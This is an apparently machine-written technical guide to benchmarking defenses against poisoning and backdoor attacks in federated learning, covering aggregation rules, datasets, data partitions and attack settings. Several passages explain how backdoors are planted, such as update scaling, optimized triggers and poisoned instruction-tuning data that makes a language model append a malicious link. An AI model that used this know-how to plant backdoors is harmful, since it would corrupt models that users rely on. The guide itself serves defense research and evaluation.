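# How to benchmark defenses against poisoning in federated learning: datasets, client partitions, malicious shares and attacks

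## Federated learning, backdoors and what a defense test has to specify

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. A central server keeps the shared model. Participants, called clients, download it, train it on their own private data and send back only the changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for mobile phones, where the most useful training data, such as what people type and which photos they keep, is also the data they least want to upload. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting credit risk.

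Federated learning hides the clients' data from the server, so the server has no direct way to tell an honest update from a dishonest one. An attacker who controls a client can use this to plant a backdoor, which makes the finished model give the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a feature the attacker chose. On other inputs, the model works normally. Researchers have published many defenses, usually with experiments in which the defense succeeds. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 defense papers and found six recurring faults of experimental design that can make a defense look safer than it is. To judge a defense, readers therefore need to know what it was tested on in more detail than the names of a dataset and an attack.

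### One round of training

The usual undefended baseline is Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the original algorithm from McMahan and colleagues. N is the number of clients in the population, and K is the number the server samples in each round. Round t goes as follows.

1. The server picks K clients at random and sends them the current model wₜ, a long list of numbers (the model's weights).
2. Each chosen client i trains that model on its own data for a few passes, or local epochs, and arrives at its own version wᵢ.
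3. The client sends back its update, the difference Δᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ.
4. The server combines the K updates and moves the shared model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · Σᵢ pᵢ Δᵢ

Here pᵢ is client i's share of the vote, and the shares add up to 1. McMahan and colleagues set it by data size, pᵢ = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ, where nᵢ is the number of training examples on client i. Much of the security literature instead sets pᵢ = 1/K, because the server cannot check nᵢ. If nine honest clients hold 500 images each and a tenth, also with 500, reports 4,500, weighting by data size gives the tenth client half the vote. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) uses equal weights for this reason. Both versions are called FedAvg, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which baseline a defense has beaten.

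The other symbol, η, is the server learning rate. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020) showed in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* that plain FedAvg is the case η = 1, in which the new model is the average of the clients' models. With η = 0.1, the server moves the model only a tenth of the way to that average. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for federated backdoors, that a backdoor took hold more slowly at η = 0.1 than at higher rates but lasted longer after the attack stopped.

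Real deployments are either cross-device or cross-silo. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, N ranges from a few thousand to billions, and the server samples a tiny fraction of them each round. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organizations such as hospitals or banks, N is at most about 100, and usually all of them take part in every round. An attacker who has compromised one phone may therefore wait a very long time for the server to sample it, while a malicious hospital can usually attack in every round.

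### What the attacker wants and what the attacker touches

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs or to prevent training from converging. A backdoor attack changes the model's output only for inputs that contain a trigger. The trigger can be a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or a feature that occurs naturally in the scene. For example, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds.

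Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, but a backdoor may not. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) add in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that the defender often doesn't know which inputs to check. Khan and colleagues instead consider untargeted poisoning the greater threat. They call attacks on a subset of inputs much weaker and test only untargeted poisoning. Their results on how test design can mislead are among the best available, but they apply to backdoors only by analogy.

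Attackers also differ in what they tamper with. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training examples, say by stamping the trigger on some images and relabelling them, and lets the normal training program run. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can alter the training procedure or the update itself, for instance by multiplying the update so that it outweighs the honest ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the FLPoison benchmark, classes attacks that do both as hybrid, including most of the backdoor attacks it catalogues. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and scaled their updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data.

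### Two numbers

A backdoor test reports at least two figures. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and its test set has 1,000 images of each class. If the attacker's target class is "bird", the tester stamps the trigger on the 9,000 test images that show something else. If the model labels 7,200 of these as birds, the ASR is 80%. If it also labels 9,000 of the 10,000 unstamped images correctly, clean accuracy is 90%. The tester leaves out the real birds because labeling them correctly would count as a success for the attack, even if the trigger had no effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that a pixel-pattern attack that failed completely still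 registered 10%, because a tenth of the images were already birds.

It is easy to do well on either attack success rate (ASR) or clean accuracy alone. A model that labels every image a bird has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. For defenses, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) observe in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server that ignores every message and always outputs zero is immune to attack but useless.

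### Where defenses act

Dao and colleagues sort defenses by the stage of the round at which they act. Some change the training on the clients. FL-WBC and FLIP are designed to make that training more robust, and local differential privacy adds noise to each update before the client sends it.

Others filter, meaning that the server looks for suspicious updates and throws them out before it combines the rest.

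- FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues' method, groups updates by the angles between them, drops those outside the majority group, shrinks overlong ones to the median length and adds random noise to the combined model; it needs more than half of the clients to be honest.
- FLDetector gives each client a suspicion score and removes the high scorers from training; it has to tell individual clients apart but needs no knowledge of their data.

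Robust aggregation, the largest family of defenses, replaces the average with a rule that reduces the influence of a few extreme updates. In the entries below, f is the number of malicious updates among the K received.

- Krum, from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, keeps a single update, the one with the smallest total squared distance to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours; it needs to know f, and its guarantee requires 2f + 2 < K, which allows at most three malicious updates in ten.
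- Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores and needs f as well as the number to keep.
- The trimmed mean takes each weight of the model separately, discards the largest and smallest fraction β of the proposed values and averages the others; the server has to choose β, which amounts to guessing an upper limit on the malicious fraction.
- The median takes the middle value for each weight and has nothing to set, though it does presuppose an honest majority.
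- Norm clipping scales down any update whose length exceeds a threshold, and needs a threshold that suits honest updates.
- FLTrust, from Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, weights each client by how closely its update resembles one that the server computes itself, for which the server needs a small clean dataset of its own.
- Robust learning rate (RLR) reverses the server's step on those weights where too few clients agree on the direction, and needs a threshold for "too few".

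The last type of defense repairs the combined model. The server can clip the model and add a little noise to it after each round, or, as in FedRecover, use stored records of past training to restore it after an attack is discovered.

These categories overlap. Khan and colleagues classify Krum and the trimmed mean as processing before aggregation, while Dao and colleagues test Krum as an aggregation rule but Multi-Krum as a filter. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but the first proof that it is robust came only in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

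The information a defense requires deserves more scrutiny than its category. No real server knows f, yet Dao and colleagues give Multi-Krum the true number of malicious updates in every round, so its scores reflect an advantage it would not have in practice. They also object to FLTrust's clean dataset because a server holding such data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning. Nearly all the server-side rules above need to see each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result, prevents this, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues stressed in 2018. Norm clipping could still work if clients proved cryptographically that their updates were short enough, but Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

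### How the early papers parted ways

Many later tests follow the pattern set by Bagdasaryan and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, whose set-ups have little in common. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 artificially among 100 clients and sampled 10 per round. In their best-known experiment, one attacker took part in one round and scaled its update up a hundredfold. Only the attacker held images with the backdoor feature. Accuracy on the backdoor task jumped to almost 100%. On a second task, word prediction, controlling 0.01% of the clients was enough to reach a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%.

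Sun and colleagues used EMNIST digits handwritten by 3,383 real people. They sampled 30 clients per round, weighted them by data size and concentrated on an attacker who appeared at fixed intervals. They also gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, so that honest training could counteract the backdoor. Under these conditions, the backdoor weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, and a tight enough norm clip contained it with almost no effect on the main task.

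The two papers seem to contradict each other, and perhaps they do. But they differ in the data, the partition, the weighting, the attacker's schedule and the honest clients' examples, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

Papers also define η differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide the summed updates by N, whereas the formula above (with equal weights) divides by K. Their η = 1 on CIFAR-10 is therefore a server rate of 0.1 in the now common notation, while Sun and colleagues' η = 1 is a server rate of 1. Copying Bagdasaryan and colleagues' value into standard code makes the server's step ten times as large and cuts the scaling an attacker needs to overwrite the model from 100 to 10.

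Later authors added their own variants. In their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) find that datasets, partitions, attack settings and metrics still differ from paper to paper.

### A running example

One of Dao and colleagues' configurations is typical enough to serve as a running example. It trains ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. The server samples K = 10 of N = 100 clients per round, and the attacker controls M = 10 of the 100, a malicious share M/N of 10%. A Dirichlet distribution with parameter α = 0.5 divides the training images unevenly, so each client sees a different mix of classes. That description would be accepted in many papers, but a reader needs all of the following to repeat the experiment.

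| What a paper must state | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Dataset and task | CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images, ten classes |
| Model and starting point | ResNet-18 after 2,000 rounds of FedAvg without an attack |
| N, K and the sampling rule | 100 and 10, at random |
| Division of the data | Dirichlet, α = 0.5, at most 500 images per client |
| Local training | Batches of 64; also the number of epochs and the learning rate |
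| Aggregation | Equal weights; server rate 0.1 where a defense uses one |
| M and the malicious share | 10 and 10% |
| When attackers take part | Whenever the server happens to sample them, over 300 rounds; then 300 rounds without an attack |
| What they submit | 20 of every 64 images poisoned, 5 × 5 pixel trigger; also the target class and any scaling of the update |
| What they share and know | Separate datasets, pooled updates and triggers, no knowledge of the server's rule |
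| Defense settings | Every threshold and assumed f; 300 warm-up rounds with the defense on and no attack |
| Measurement | ASR averaged over the last 30 attack rounds; clean accuracy from a separate run without an attack; also the number of repeated runs |

On average, one malicious update enters each round of this example, though the number varies. The example doesn't closely match either kind of deployment. A hundred clients would fit a cross-silo federation, but all of them would normally take part in every round. Sampling a few clients per round belongs to the cross-device setting, for which Sun and colleagues suggest ten million phones or more as a realistic population. At that scale, a malicious share of 10% would mean at least a million compromised phones.

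## Datasets and model architectures

Researchers test most federated defenses on datasets drawn from the same ten or so, including CIFAR-10, which the running example uses. They differ in difficulty, in the model usually trained on them, and in whether the clients correspond to real people.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Examples | Usual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes, grayscale | Artificial | 60,000 | LeNet |
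| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, 10 classes, grayscale | Artificial | 60,000 | LeNet or similar |
| CIFAR-10 | Small color photographs, 10 classes | Artificial | 50,000 | ResNet-18, VGG |
| CIFAR-100 | Small color photographs, 100 classes | Artificial | 50,000 | ResNet-18, VGG |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | Artificial | 39,209 | ResNet-18 or a smaller network |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Color photographs, 200 classes | Artificial | 100,000 | ResNet-18 |
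| FEMNIST | Handwritten letters and digits, 62 classes | 3,550 writers | 805,263 | LeNet |
| Sentiment140 | Tweets, positive or negative | 660,120 users | 1,600,498 | ALBERT |
| Reddit | Next-word prediction | 83,293 authors | 20,542,607 | LSTM |
| StackOverflow | Next-word or tag prediction | 342,477 users | 135,818,730 | LSTM |

In the first six rows, the examples are training images and the tester chooses the number of clients, most often 100. The counts for FEMNIST, Sentiment140 and Reddit come from Dao and colleagues, and those for StackOverflow come from Khan and colleagues.

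The last four datasets record who wrote each example, so the tester can make each person a client. Each client then has one person's handwriting or vocabulary, and some clients have far more data than others. Caldas and colleagues took this approach in LEAF, a collection of federated benchmarks they released in 2018. The six image collections above them have no such record, so the tester has to divide them artificially, usually with a Dirichlet distribution.

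When each client holds one real user's data, it can have very little to train on. Sentiment140 averages fewer than 2.5 tweets per user, so a typical client has too few to fill a batch of 64 or to poison 20 examples in every batch, as the attackers in the running example do. For Reddit, Dao and colleagues kept only authors with at least 100 posts.

Papers can also use different data under the same dataset name. Khan and colleagues describe FEMNIST as having 3,400 writers and 671,585 images, while the table lists 3,550 writers and 805,263 images. They train on only 300 of the writers, all of whom take part in every round. Sun and colleagues used only the digits. A paper should therefore state the dataset version, the number of users kept and the minimum amount of data required per user.

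All four user-based datasets suit cross-device learning. None comes from hospitals or banks, so cross-silo tests mostly run on artificially divided photographs. FLamby, a collection of healthcare datasets from 2022, would be closer to real cross-silo data, but it does not appear in Khan and colleagues' table of 50 defense papers.

### What 50 defense papers used

Khan and colleagues recorded the datasets, division of the data, training algorithm, type of deployment, attacks and method of measuring accuracy in 50 papers from leading venues. Each of these six has its own pitfall.

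- Some datasets resist attack by themselves. About 30% of the papers rely on MNIST.
- About half of the papers give every client data from the same distribution.
- About 40% train with FedSGD, in which a client sends a single gradient instead of training for several passes. Training then takes more rounds, and the attacker gets more chances.
- Only 24% test the cross-device setting.
- About 40% use simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels.
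- Only 4% measure accuracy client by client.

The paper's MNIST figure doesn't match its own table. According to the abstract, around 30% of the papers it covers "solely use" MNIST, and the body gives the same percentage without "solely". The table lists MNIST for 35 of the 50 papers (70%) and MNIST alone for six (12%). The body also puts FEMNIST at 20%, while the table lists it for 13 papers (26%). Image classification does dominate, but the claim that the papers rely on it exclusively is overstated, since a few use tweets, Reddit posts or news articles.

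More papers use MNIST than the abstract suggests, but fewer rely on it alone. Most papers that use MNIST add a harder dataset, usually CIFAR-10. A reader needs to check whether the defense also worked on the harder dataset or whether the claim of robustness is based only on MNIST.

### How an easy dataset flatters a defense

Khan and colleagues then re-tested three defenses that need different amounts of history. The trimmed mean uses only the current round, FLDetector uses the last few rounds, and FedRecover uses stored records of the whole training run. The malicious share was 20%. In the main attack, Stat-Opt, the attackers average the honest updates and send an update that moves every weight in the opposite direction. They know the server's rule and, in most of the experiments, the honest updates as well, which makes them stronger than most real attackers.

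When clients trained locally in the style of FedAvg, a poisoning attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by less than one point on MNIST and by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere the paper reports the MNIST drop as 98% to 96%, which is still far smaller than the drop on CIFAR-10. Tests on MNIST alone would therefore make the trimmed mean look robust. The same attack did more damage on MNIST when clients trained with FedSGD, where accuracy fell from 92% to 80%.

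An easy task helps the defense because honest clients send similar updates, so a malicious one stands out. On a harder task, or with more varied clients, honest updates differ more and a malicious one can go unnoticed. Fast training also helps the defense by giving attackers less time. On MNIST, the model reached 98% within 50 rounds.

A defense may also score well without having any effect, if plain averaging would have survived the same attack on the same data. This is easy to check by running undefended FedAvg under every attack on every dataset and reporting its results next to the defended ones.

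FLDetector gave the most extreme result. Khan and colleagues ran it on three datasets with either the images or the labels slightly perturbed. It detected every malicious client and flagged no honest ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it detected no malicious clients on FEMNIST. The original FLDetector paper had also tested on FEMNIST, so including a harder dataset does not guarantee that a result will hold under small changes.

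FedRecover brought MNIST accuracy back to 91%, one point below its level without an attack, but fell 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. Part of that shortfall is unrelated to the attack, because FedRecover estimates most client updates instead of requesting them again. On these two harder datasets, it failed to recover fully even when nobody had attacked the original training.

The experiments can't show how much of these results is due to the images themselves, because the network and the clients also changed between datasets. The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet-20 with 100 artificial clients, while the FEMNIST experiments used a smaller network with 300 real writers. Those writers differ from one another more than the MNIST clients do, so FLDetector's failure may come from how the data was divided rather than from the difficulty of the task. The attacks were also untargeted,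 so backdoors may still succeed on a dataset where these attacks failed.

### Datasets that are hard for the attacker

A dataset can also make a defense look effective by making the attack less successful. Dao and colleagues ran five backdoor attacks on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST with a malicious share of 10%. These are the attack success rates against undefended FedAvg, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

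| Attack | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern: the same patch of pixels throughout | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Distributed pattern: each attacker plants one piece of the trigger | 37.8% | 0.2% |
| Edge case: rare inputs serve as the trigger | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| A3FL: the attackers optimize a small patch as training proceeds | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| IBA: a separate network generates the trigger | 100.0% | 97.6% |

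Dao and colleagues conclude that optimized triggers work less well on small grayscale images, which leave the attacker less room to search for an effective pattern. Their conclusion fits A3FL but hardly fits IBA, which also optimizes its trigger and lost only 2.4 points.

Even for A3FL, image size can't be the whole explanation. A3FL reached 98.6% on the same FEMNIST images when the server replaced averaging with RFA, a rule based on the geometric median of the updates. The FEMNIST setup also used a different model, a natural partition, 30 clients per round instead of 10 and a slightly smaller trigger, any of which may have contributed.

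Whatever the cause, the choice of dataset can greatly change how effective a defense appears. Under the coordinate-wise median, A3FL succeeded 53.7% of the time on FEMNIST and 98.9% on CIFAR-10. A paper that used only FEMNIST could present the median as a partial defense against A3FL, although most of the attack's failures on that dataset also occurred without the median.

The choice of dataset can reverse the ranking of defenses. Against the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 83% of the malicious updates, while DeepSight, which inspects updates for signs of a trained backdoor and then clusters them, caught 10%. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught 26% and DeepSight caught 94%. In both tests, Multi-Krum received the true number of malicious updates, which is an unrealistic advantage.

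### Which models, and whether the choice matters

The standard models are small and mostly old. LeNet is a convolutional network from the 1990s for recognizing digits. ResNet-18 is deeper and has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. It also uses batch normalization, whose running statistics need separate handling when a server combines models. VGG networks stack convolutional layers without shortcuts. For text, an LSTM processes one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words, and ALBERT is a compact transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

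Dao and colleagues kept every model under 20 million parameters because phones and similar devices have limited memory and computing power. Their LSTM stores 200 numbers for each of 50,000 words, so its vocabulary table accounts for about 10 million of its parameters. Small models suit cross-device learning, but tests on them provide little evidence about how defenses perform when organizations jointly tune a language model a thousand times as large.

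The architecture is likely to affect how well a defense works. Krum, for example, measures the distance between two updates over all the weights at once. If an attacker changes only a few layers, those changes make up a smaller part of the distance in a network with many other layers, because ordinary differences between honest clients add up across them. Some backdoor attacks already target a few critical layers for this reason.

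There is little direct evidence on how the choice of architecture affects results. In the main CIFAR-10 tests by Khan and colleagues, which used ResNet-20, the trimmed mean lost up to 50 points of accuracy. In a later experiment on class balance, they switched to AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and accuracy fell by 28 points, from 70.8% to 42.7%. The architecture may explain the gap, but this is at most a hint, because the paper doesn't present the two experiments as a comparison or show that everything else was equal.

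Broader benchmarks usually vary the model along with the data. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran backdoor attacks against ResNet-18 on images, TinyBERT (a small transformer) on text, and a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) on tables. They sampled attackers at random and gave clients unequal data, devices and connections.

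Under these conditions, several attacks remained strong on images and text, but the results were different on tabular data. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records with 6,170 binary features, the edge-case attack worked consistently, but three others did much worse. On Purchase100, a set of shopping histories, the distributed attack reached a high success rate at one setting, where clean accuracy also collapsed. Chen and colleagues tested no defenses. Each type of data also had its own model, so nobody can tell from these results whether the tabular data or the perceptron made the attacks fail.

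The text experiment by Dao and colleagues has a similar gap, since they published no defense results for either of its models, an LSTM and ALBERT. The task was next-word prediction. The attacker picks a sentence, and the attack succeeds when the model, given all but the last word, predicts that word. Malicious clients poisoned all their examples and scaled up their updates. Attack success stayed above 95% for both models, even for 200 rounds after the attack ended. The experiment therefore shows that the models are vulnerable but not which defense would help.

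### Tuning large language models

In federated instruction tuning, organizations jointly train an existing language model to follow instructions, each using its own question-and-answer data. Sending billions of weights would take a lot of bandwidth, so the usual method, LoRA, freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. Clients and the server exchange only these matrices, so a defense that compares updates can compare nothing else.

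*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to study a threat that the standard test leaves out. Every client is honest, but outsiders have slipped poisoned examples into the data that the clients collect from users and third parties. The main experiments use 25 clients and poison 10% of each client's data, which is about 20 of 200 examples per client on three of the four question-answering datasets. The backdoor makes the model add a misleading sentence, with a malicious link, to its answer.

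The attack works here even though the malicious share M/N is zero. Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, attack success stayed above 90% in 12 of 16 cases under Krum, 12 under the median and 13 under the trimmed mean, compared with 13 with no defense. This is expected because these rules screen for a minority of unusual updates, and there is no such minority when every client holds the same proportion of poison.

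Zhao and colleagues' defense, ProtegoFed, screens individual training examples rather than clients. Before training starts, each client computes the gradient for each of its examples, which shows how that example would change the model. It converts the gradients into frequencies, much as image compression does, and groups them. Each client sends the center of its largest group to the server, which combines the centers into a common reference point. The client then keeps only the examples that fall into the same group as that reference point. In the main experiments, this removed at least 92% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to zero in all 16 cases. The defense stops working if most of the examples on every client are poisoned.

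*ProtegoFed* also contains the clearest comparison of models, because it tests nine language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same dataset. Without a defense, attack success ranged from 78% to 99%, with no steady trend by size. It was 99% for Llama-2-7B and 78% for Vicuna-7B, which share an architecture but differ in their earlier training, so the starting weights can evidently matter as much as the architecture.

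With ProtegoFed, attack success was zero for all nine models, but the defense discarded more clean examples on some models than on others, which attack success doesn't measure. On Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, it separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly. On Llama-3.2-1B, the published detection scores imply that nearly half of the examples it discarded were clean.

In instruction tuning, the fraction of poisoned data on each client becomes a separate parameter from the number of malicious clients, so a paper needs to state both. It also needs to name the base model, its exact version and the layers that LoRA modifies. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the output matches the attacker's text exactly. A clean model would almost never produce that text by accident, while an image classifier with ten classes can predict the target class by mistake far more often.

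### Graph networks

Graph neural networks classify data made of linked items, such as papers that cite one another or atoms in a molecule. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) benchmarks backdoor attacks on graph neural networks trained by federated learning. It covers 13 datasets, including citation networks, shopping networks and molecules, with 1,725 configurations and more than 8,000 runs.

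In a backdoor attack on graph data, the trigger is a small subgraph that the attacker attaches to the data. A tester must specify how many nodes it has, how the attacker generated its links and where the attacker attaches it, such as to random nodes or to those with the most links. The data each client holds depends on the task. In graph-level tasks, each client holds separate graphs, such as molecules, and the model labels whole graphs. In node-level tasks, each client holds part of one large graph, and the model labels individual nodes.

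In node-level tasks, unlike tasks on photographs, an example can belong to more than one client. Clients' parts of the graph can overlap, by 10% in the default setting and by up to 50% in others. An honest client may then hold a clean copy of a node that the attacker has poisoned, and training on that copy would work against the backdoor. Benchmark reports therefore need to state the overlap.

Liu and colleagues also measure attack success separately on malicious and normal clients. The rate on normal clients shows whether the backdoor has spread beyond the clients the attacker controls. Their design also improves on the image benchmarks by testing three graph architectures on the same datasets, so a reader can compare architectures without changing the data.

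### The smallest adequate choice

A paper that claims a general defense against backdoors needs at least three datasets. One should be CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, because optimized triggers reach full strength there and many earlier papers used the same combination, so new results can be compared with theirs. Another should be FEMNIST partitioned by its real writers. Defenses that look for outliers have the most trouble when honest clients differ, and the results for DeepSight and Multi-Krum show that a ranking of defenses on CIFAR-10 may not hold on FEMNIST.

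The third dataset should be text, tested with the defense enabled. Khan and colleagues also recommend adding a language dataset to CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. Reddit or StackOverflow is a better choice than Sentiment140, where most clients have too little data for the usual poisoning rates to be meaningful. MNIST is fine for debugging, but a good result on it should not count as evidence that a defense works.

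Researchers should repeat the test with a second architecture on at least one of the three datasets, keeping everything else the same. This takes only one more set of runs, and without it a reader can't separate the effect of the model from that of the data. Fewer datasets are enough for a narrower claim if they match it. A defense for hospitals should be tested on medical records divided by hospital. A defense for instruction tuning should be tested on a current language model, including a test in which honest clients hold poisoned data, because rules that rely on honest clients outnumbering malicious ones have already failed that test.

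## How data are divided among clients

The running example divides CIFAR-10 among its clients with a Dirichlet distribution (α = 0.5). Many papers give about this much detail, but two laboratories can follow such a description exactly and produce clients with quite different data.

### Three kinds of skew

If every client's data come from the same distribution, the data are IID, and each client holds roughly a small sample of the whole dataset. Real data depart from this in several ways, and *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark built around three of them.

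- Label skew: clients hold the classes in different proportions. Skin cancer, for example, may be more common among patients in one country than in another.
- Quantity skew: some clients have more data than others, though all of it comes from the same distribution.
- Feature skew: the inputs themselves differ, as when two people write the same word in different hands.

In one set of experiments, label skew made training harder than quantity skew did. Most tests of defenses try to create label skew alone, which is difficult. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that researchers who create one kind of skew often introduce another by accident. One of the two common Dirichlet partitions introduces a second kind of skew in this way.

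### Two partitions with one name

A draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of proportions that add up to 1. When the distribution's parameter α is small, one or two entries make up nearly all of the total, and when it is large, the entries are almost equal. Testers use these draws in two ways.

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw class proportions for each client:

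1. Fix the number of images per client, which is 500 for CIFAR-10 and 100 clients.
2. For each client, draw C proportions, one per class.
3. Give the client that proportion of its 500 images from each class.

Every client gets 500 images, so there is label skew but no quantity skew. Their follow-up, *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020), draws the images without replacement, and 100 clients with 500 images each use up the whole training set. The number of truck images needed for all the clients' mixes will rarely be exactly the 5,000 available, and the same is true of other classes. Some classes therefore run out early, and unless the code has a rule for this, the last clients get a different mix from the one drawn for them.

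The other form draws client proportions for each class:

1. For each class, draw N proportions, one per client.
2. Give each client that proportion of the images in the class.
3. Repeat for all C classes. A client's size is whatever its shares add up to.

With many clients and equally large classes, both forms give a client nearly the same class mix at the same α, but client sizes differ greatly between them. In the per-class form, the standard deviation of client size is about 1/√(Cα) of the mean. For CIFAR-10 split among 100 clients, the mean is 500 images, and the standard deviation is about 220 at α = 0.5 and 475 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, roughly one client in ten gets fewer than 50 images. Some programs therefore repeat the draw until every client has a minimum number of images, which changes the distribution again.

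Client size affects a defense because it affects the length of honest updates. With batches of 64, a client with 500 images takes eight training steps per epoch and a client with 50 takes one. Li and colleagues point out that clients taking more steps tend to send longer updates. Norm clipping acts on length directly, and Krum's distances depend on it, so both rules will treat honest clients differently under the two forms.

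In the running example, Dao and colleagues describe their partition in the usual way, which fits both the per-client and per-class forms, so a reader has to check the code to find out which they used. The difference matters because they limit each client to at most 500 images. That limit would change nothing in the per-client form but would discard about a sixth of the training set in the per-class form.

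### What α = 0.5 means in practice

The value of α is easier to interpret when converted into an effective number of classes per client. If a client's class proportions are q₁ to q_C, the sum of their squares is the probability that two images drawn at random from that client, with replacement, belong to the same class. For a client with m equally common classes, the sum is 1/m, so the inverse of the sum can serve as the effective number of classes.

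For the per-client form, each q has an expected square of (α + 1) / (C(Cα + 1)). Adding up C of them gives

E[Σ q²] = (α + 1) / (Cα + 1)

When a client's class proportions are drawn from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with ten classes and α = 0.5, the expected sum of their squares is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. The reciprocal gives four effective classes. A client with about this value might hold 205 images of cats, 110 of ships, 75 of frogs, 45 of dogs, 30 of deer, 20 of trucks, 10 of birds, 5 of horses and none of cars or planes.

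The same formula gives about 2.5 effective classes at α = 0.2 and 5.3 at α = 0.9. Dao and colleagues found that backdoor papers use different values of α, with 0.2 in the paper on the defense BackdoorIndicator, 0.5 in the papers that introduced the distributed, edge-case and IBA attacks, and 0.9 in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper and the A3FL paper. Honest clients in the papers that use 0.9 have about twice as many effective classes as those in the BackdoorIndicator tests.

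The symbol α has two meanings. Hsu and colleagues write the distribution as Dir(αp), where p lists the overall class proportions and adds up to 1. Other papers, including *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), write Dir(α·1), where 1 is a list of C ones. The formula above follows this second convention. With ten equally common classes, Hsu and colleagues' α must be ten times as large to give the same distribution. An α of 0.5 therefore leaves a client with 1.4 effective classes under their convention, compared with 4 under the other.

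Strong skew hurts training even without an attack. Hsu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 5 of 100 clients per round and one local epoch, and FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as the clients became more skewed, against 86% for ordinary centralized training. Learning rates across two orders of magnitude worked well when clients were nearly identical, but only a narrow range did when clients were skewed and few participated per round. If a defense loses accuracy at a low α, the cause may therefore be the partition, or a learning rate suited to a less skewed partition. The fair comparison is with FedAvg on the same partition, without an attack, with the learning rate tuned for both methods.

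### Groups, shards and real people

Research on untargeted poisoning often uses another method, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* by Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019). The tester splits the clients evenly into C groups, one per class. An image of class i goes to group i with probability q and to each other group with probability (1 − q)/(C − 1). The image then goes to a random client in that group.

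With ten classes, q = 0.1 gives IID data. Fang and colleagues use q = 0.5 by default, and *FLTrust* also uses it. At this setting, a digit 5 has a 50% chance of going to group 5 and a 5.6% chance of going to each other group. A CIFAR-10 client then holds about 250 images of its main class and 28 of each other class. Its effective number of classes is 1 / (q² + (1 − q)²/(C − 1)), where C is the number of classes, or 3.6 here. The number of images per client varies only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 22.

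Skew increases with q but decreases with α. Papers call both parameters "the degree of non-IID" or "bias", so a value of 0.9 can mean 1.2 effective classes if it refers to q or 5.3 if it refers to α. Khan and colleagues' description of the group method mistakenly gives the share for the other groups as q/(C − 1), which makes the probabilities add up to 2q instead of 1.

The oldest artificial partition uses shards. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 shards of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so every client had 600 images and most had only two of the ten digits. FedAvg still reached 99% accuracy on this partition, though it needed more rounds than with IID data. Hsu and colleagues consider such partitions somewhat unrealistic because real clients have more complicated mixtures of classes.

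A natural partition, such as FEMNIST by writer or Reddit by author, produces all three kinds of skew at once. None of the artificial methods above produces feature skew. After a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10, for example, the truck images on different clients still come from the same distribution.

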